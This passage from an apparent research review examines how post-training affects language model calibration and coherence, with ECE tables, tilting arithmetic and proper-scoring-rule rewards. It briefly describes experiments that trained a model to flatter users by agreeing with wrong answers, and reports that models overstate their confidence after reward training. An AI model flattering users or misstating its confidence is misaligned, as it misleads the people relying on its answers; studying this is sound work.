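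Models seem to be incoherent partly for a reason the argument sets aside. The token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B are already inconsistent with the meaning of "not", so averaging its answers would not make them coherent. Goldstein's conclusion still describes many current systems well when they answer in separate conversations. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports Dutch books and money pumps that extract money from language models directly. It also finds that interventions affect these violations, which would be surprising if the architecture guaranteed them.

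Another possibility is that a model has coherent beliefs that its statements don't express. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) derives a model's degree of belief from its token probabilities for affirmative and negative answers. Goldstein replies that these probabilities aren't beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to cause actions, whereas a language model just outputs probable text. The flight recommender trained on the ideal assistant is a partial counterexample, because its recommendations often followed the preferences that Tsvilodub and colleagues injected.

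Goldstein accepts that a model can be coherent within a single conversation, where it can see and build on its earlier answers. The results of Filbry and colleagues support this, but the consistency may depend on what the model has written down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick a secret number or object and answer questions about it. After each answer, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation what the secret was. In nearly every game the secret changed at least once, even when the visible answers contained no contradiction. Stating the choice in the conversation prevented these changes.

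A written record would also undermine Goldstein's suggestion that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system, because a system that reviewed its past trades could refuse to trade in a cycle. For scientific work, Filbry and colleagues recommend storing an agent's current beliefs explicitly, so that people can inspect them and separate conversations start from the same probabilities.

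## Measurements of calibration before and after post-training

A model's probabilities can be perfectly consistent with one another and still overstate how often the model is right. Many researchers therefore compare confidence with accuracy, and usually find that post-training makes language models overconfident. The increase in overconfidence varies with the type of training and how researchers measure confidence, and a few experiments found almost none.

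### Calibration and coherence

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. Three forecasters see the results and state a probability of disease.

| Forecaster | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a prior of 10% | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Bayesian with a prior of 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
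| Forecaster who always states the base rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The Bayesian with a prior of 50% is coherent and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but only 31% of the patients who get an 80% forecast have the disease. The forecaster who always says 10% ignores the test but is calibrated, because 10% of all patients have the disease.

Li and colleagues note in their study of Jev that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated, so checking for contradictions can't reveal a bad prior. Training for calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Jev's developer trained it for calibrated decisions, yet its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels add up to 1.14 on average.

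### Why log loss favours calibration

Base models seem to be calibrated because they are trained to minimise log loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain this by considering simple corrections to a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of two-choice questions, but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying that probability by 0.64 and renormalising brings it down to 0.6, which lowers the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its loss, and they assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn.

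The correction reweights answers by an exponential factor, as reward training does. For a well-trained base model, this kind of reweighting would not reduce the log loss. Reward training then reweights the model's answers to increase reward.

Calibration is harder on open questions than on multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but start with different tokens, so to correct its confidence in Paris, a model must adjust the probability of each first token according to the answers it is likely to lead to. Calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee that the model can do this. Token calibration is averaged over all positions, and most tokens only settle grammar or spelling, so a model could be overconfident about the few tokens that decide an answer with little effect on the average. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict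 calibration over whole answers only when a model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. For each trivia or maths question, they sampled 50 replies, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned in writing before answering maths questions, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others. This fits the prediction, since a model can rarely predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The theory is incomplete because only one of its three steps has been fully proved.

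### Expected calibration error

Most studies summarise calibration as expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and measure the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

In the disease example, the Bayesian with the bad prior has an ECE of 0.26. The other two forecasters both have an ECE of zero, although one of them ignores the test and just states the base rate. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), distinguishes the two. Lower scores are better, and the Bayesian with the correct prior scores 0.075, the forecaster who states the base rate 0.09, and the Bayesian with the bad prior 0.16.

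Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that ECE depends on the choice of bins and is statistically biased. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 25 claims a probability of 50%, the share that turn out to be true will differ from 50% by about eight percentage points on average, just by chance. Opposite errors can also cancel. If a model states 70% confidence on equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, and gets 90% of the history questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, its ECE is zero.

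A model's accuracy also affects its expected calibration error (ECE). If a model always states 100% confidence, its ECE equals its error rate, so it looks better calibrated whenever it gets more answers right.

Measures of a model's confidence include token probabilities, agreement between sampled answers, and confidence estimates the model states as numbers. Some studies score only the answer the model chose, while others score every option. Comparisons within a study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

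### What tilting does to confidence

Reward training with a KL penalty would change these figures even if it worked perfectly. Suppose a calibrated base model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. A program gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. If the model can't distinguish the questions where A is correct from those where B is, each answer's average reward over many similar questions equals its chance of being right. At β = 0.25, the likelihood ratio is e^(0.4/0.25), or about 5. This raises the odds of A from 2.3 to 11.6 and its probability from 0.7 to 0.92.

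The 0.92 is now how often the model should answer A to score well, rather than the probability that A is correct. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model will look overconfident by 22 percentage points if 0.92 is read as its confidence.

| Starting probability | After tilting at β = 0.25 | After dividing the tilted log odds by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
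| 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.90 |

The last column uses temperature scaling, which divides a model's log odds by a constant called the temperature. This scaling nearly recovers the starting probabilities, so the model's outputs still contain information about its original confidence after this kind of tilt.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found much the same in an early model trained with RLHF. It looked very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. They also warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature can't fix. The match of 2.5 with the table is partly luck, since 0.25 is only an illustrative value of β and RLHF does not reward an answer's chance of being right.

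Tilting need not affect the confidence a model states in words. Suppose the base model writes "A, 70% sure" 70% of the time and "B, 30% sure" 30% of the time. If the reward depends only on the answer, the tilted model might write the first reply 92% of the time. The answers it gives with 70% confidence are still right 70% of the time, and those it gives with 30% confidence are still right 30% of the time.

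This protection holds only if the base model's stated confidence was accurate, training reaches the optimum, and the reward does not depend on tone. At β = 0.25, a reward 0.5 higher for an assertive wording than for a cautious one would multiply the assertive wording's relative odds by e², or about 7.4.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the other well-known early source. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that RLHF hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. They also looked for calibration results in the reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. Most of the recent measurements therefore come from open models.

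Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. They tested the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and in the usual chat format, and calculated ECE from the token probabilities of all four options.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
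|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

ECE rose in every case, but by less for the larger model in each family. Accuracy improved by 3.7 percentage points on average with the plain prompt and by another 1.1 with the chat format.

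Asking the models to state a percentage didn't improve calibration. Their stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in the chat format. These figures look extreme partly because the researchers asked about all four options in turn, three of which are wrong. A model that stated 90% for every option would have an ECE of 0.65.

The same study found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. The researchers placed an identical answer in either the model's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the model's message, depending on how they asked. Authorship carried no information about which answer was correct, because the researchers had inserted every option in turn. Otherwise, a Bayesian might have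 some reason to trust the model's own answer more, since a model usually gives the answer it considers most likely. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed little difference when it stated its confidence in words or percentages.

### Confidence after each stage of training

An instruction-tuned model has usually been through several kinds of training, so comparing it with its base model can't show which kind worsened its calibration. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Tülu 3, an open version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after each training stage. The researchers asked 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

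| Stage | Confident answers | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7% | 63 | 4% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 14% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 24% | 621 | 12% |
| RLVR | 28% | 852 | 13% |

The number of confident errors grew more than thirteenfold, but confident correct answers also became much more common. The last column accounts for this and rises about threefold. Even an error rate of 13% doesn't prove overconfidence by itself, because a three-token answer can pass the threshold with a total probability of 0.86. The paper's tables also give different counts of the base model's confident errors (23, 38 and 63), so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

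Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B from different stages of training. The version trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version fine-tuned only on demonstrations were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this, since fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the log loss and DPO does not. The Tülu results suggest that fine-tuning on demonstrations can also harm calibration somewhat. This may be because the log loss favours calibration on text like the demonstrations, which may not include obscure facts.

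The effect of RLHF on calibration depends on the reward. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B with a standard reward model, and its ECE on school maths problems rose from 0.12 to 0.18. When they instead used a reward model that favoured Gemma's most confident answers, ECE stayed at about 0.13 and accuracy rose from 85.6% to 88.1%.

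On an easy science test, the same method cut Gemma's ECE from 0.16 to 0.05. Gemma answered 97% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could have contributed at most 0.03 to the original ECE. The rest was underconfidence, which a reward for confidence should reduce.

Training a model to flatter users also did little measurable harm to its calibration in one experiment. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse: ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). The training was short, and the model had corrected the wrong answer in two of the three replies that Sahoo checked beforehand. Longer or stronger training might have a larger effect.

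RLVR has clearer effects. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tested it on a mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, scoring 0.312 on a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence, and this rose to 0.362 afterwards.

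Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. After ordinary RLVR, the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on these questions but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets. The fall is misleading, because the model's confidence no longer helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE after training matched its error rate in both cases (37% and 46%), as it would if the model always stated 100% confidence.

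### Rival explanations

Tilting can explain why probabilities become sharper even when the reward is perfect. In the example with two answers, it also preserves the ranking of questions by the model's confidence, so a single temperature should correct most of the resulting miscalibration.

Kadavath and colleagues found one temperature that worked on several tests, but Jin, Wang and colleagues say in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) that a temperature fitted to one dataset often fails on another. Tilting could still be responsible for the miscalibration if the reward separates good answers from bad ones more sharply in some subjects than in others.

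Huang and colleagues found that agreement between sampled answers was a useful sign of correctness in base models but almost useless in tuned ones. This looks like a loss of information, but heavy tilting could produce much the same result, because ten samples can't distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999.

Another explanation is that reward models are biased. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. Training on such a reward still tilts the model's distribution, but towards assertive wording, so it can distort stated confidence as well as token probabilities. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because confidence also rises under RLVR, which needs no reward model.

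Xiao and colleagues blame "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates on preferred answers and ignores alternatives that might be right. Huang and colleagues' analysis of DPO suggests how this could happen. When the data contain a single judgment between two answers, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model's margin in favour of the preferred answer grows. No finite margin is best, so in Bayesian terms one person's choice counts as unlimited evidence. If the data instead recorded that 73% of annotators preferred that answer and the rest disagreed, the best margin would be one unit of reward.

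An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this account. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes through the same data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped the margin, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and kept its accuracy.

Ma and colleagues offer a proof that in RLVR without an entropy term, every optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct answer. But the filtered model is also optimal, so any collapse must be partly due to how training proceeds.

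The chat format contributes to miscalibration, but studies disagree on how much. It accounts for about a sixth of the rise in ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured. In Huang and colleagues' tests on three models, removing the format eliminated 47–83% of confident errors. Some of this disagreement may arise because a small change in average confidence can greatly change the number of errors above a high confidence threshold. Both teams conclude that weight changes matter more than the format, but Huang and colleagues' counts for Llama 3 8B, where removing the format had the largest effect, don't support this well.

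Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmarks encourage guessing. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, they pointed out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 5% chance of being right then scores higher on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead lost three points and a right one earned one, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The incentive to guess explains well why models answer questions they should decline. It explains overconfidence less well, because a model could guess and still say that it is only 5% sure.

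### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers can reward accurate confidence directly by using a proper scoring rule, a scoring method under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The log loss and the Brier score are both proper. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

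The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p, so honest reporting is optimal. Honest reporting would not be optimal under absolute error, because with p = 0.7, stating 100% gives an average error of 0.3, while stating 70% gives 0.42.

The Brier penalty alone gives a model no reason to be right, since it could give an absurd answer and state 0%. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the penalty from the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer. The expected reward becomes

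p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

If the stated confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the same approach works with other bounded scoring rules but not with the log score. With the log score, an honest answer at p = 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

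They compared this reward with ordinary RLVR and with RLVR plus a second large model trained to estimate confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
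|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR and a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. But a model that stated 62%, the average accuracy, for every question would have an even lower ECE. Its Brier score would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so most of the improvement came from learning the average accuracy and less from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. The trained model did learn to distinguish them to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.69. On other datasets its calibration error is still large, though about half that of the RLVR model.

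Other teams report giving up more accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that rewarding calibration over the meanings of answers reduced ECE by 64% on the training task and 31% on others, averaged over three model families. However, the method kept only about 70% of RLVR's accuracy gain on the training task.

Ma and colleagues explain why accuracy and calibration can conflict during training even if they are compatible at the optimum. An overconfident model's most confident replies are also its most accurate, so training that lowers average confidence by making those replies rarer also lowers accuracy. They therefore reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that training can adjust the stated confidence without discouraging the reply. They also compare the stated confidence with the share of right answers in a group of attempts, which is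 a steadier target than a single result. On five maths benchmarks, this method reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO.

Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty, and adding one would weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the starting model states 95% confidence nine times out of ten and 70% the rest of the time. Stating 70% gives only 0.0625 more reward on average than stating 95%. With a penalty weight of β = 0.25, the optimal model would state 70% only 12% of the time, compared with 98% at β = 0.01.

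Training for calibration also improved coherence somewhat. When Damani and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning on the same question, the model trained with the Brier penalty was less likely to give contradictory answers high confidence. The reward never compared answers with each other, but a model that accurately reports each answer's chance of being right can't give two incompatible answers 90% each.
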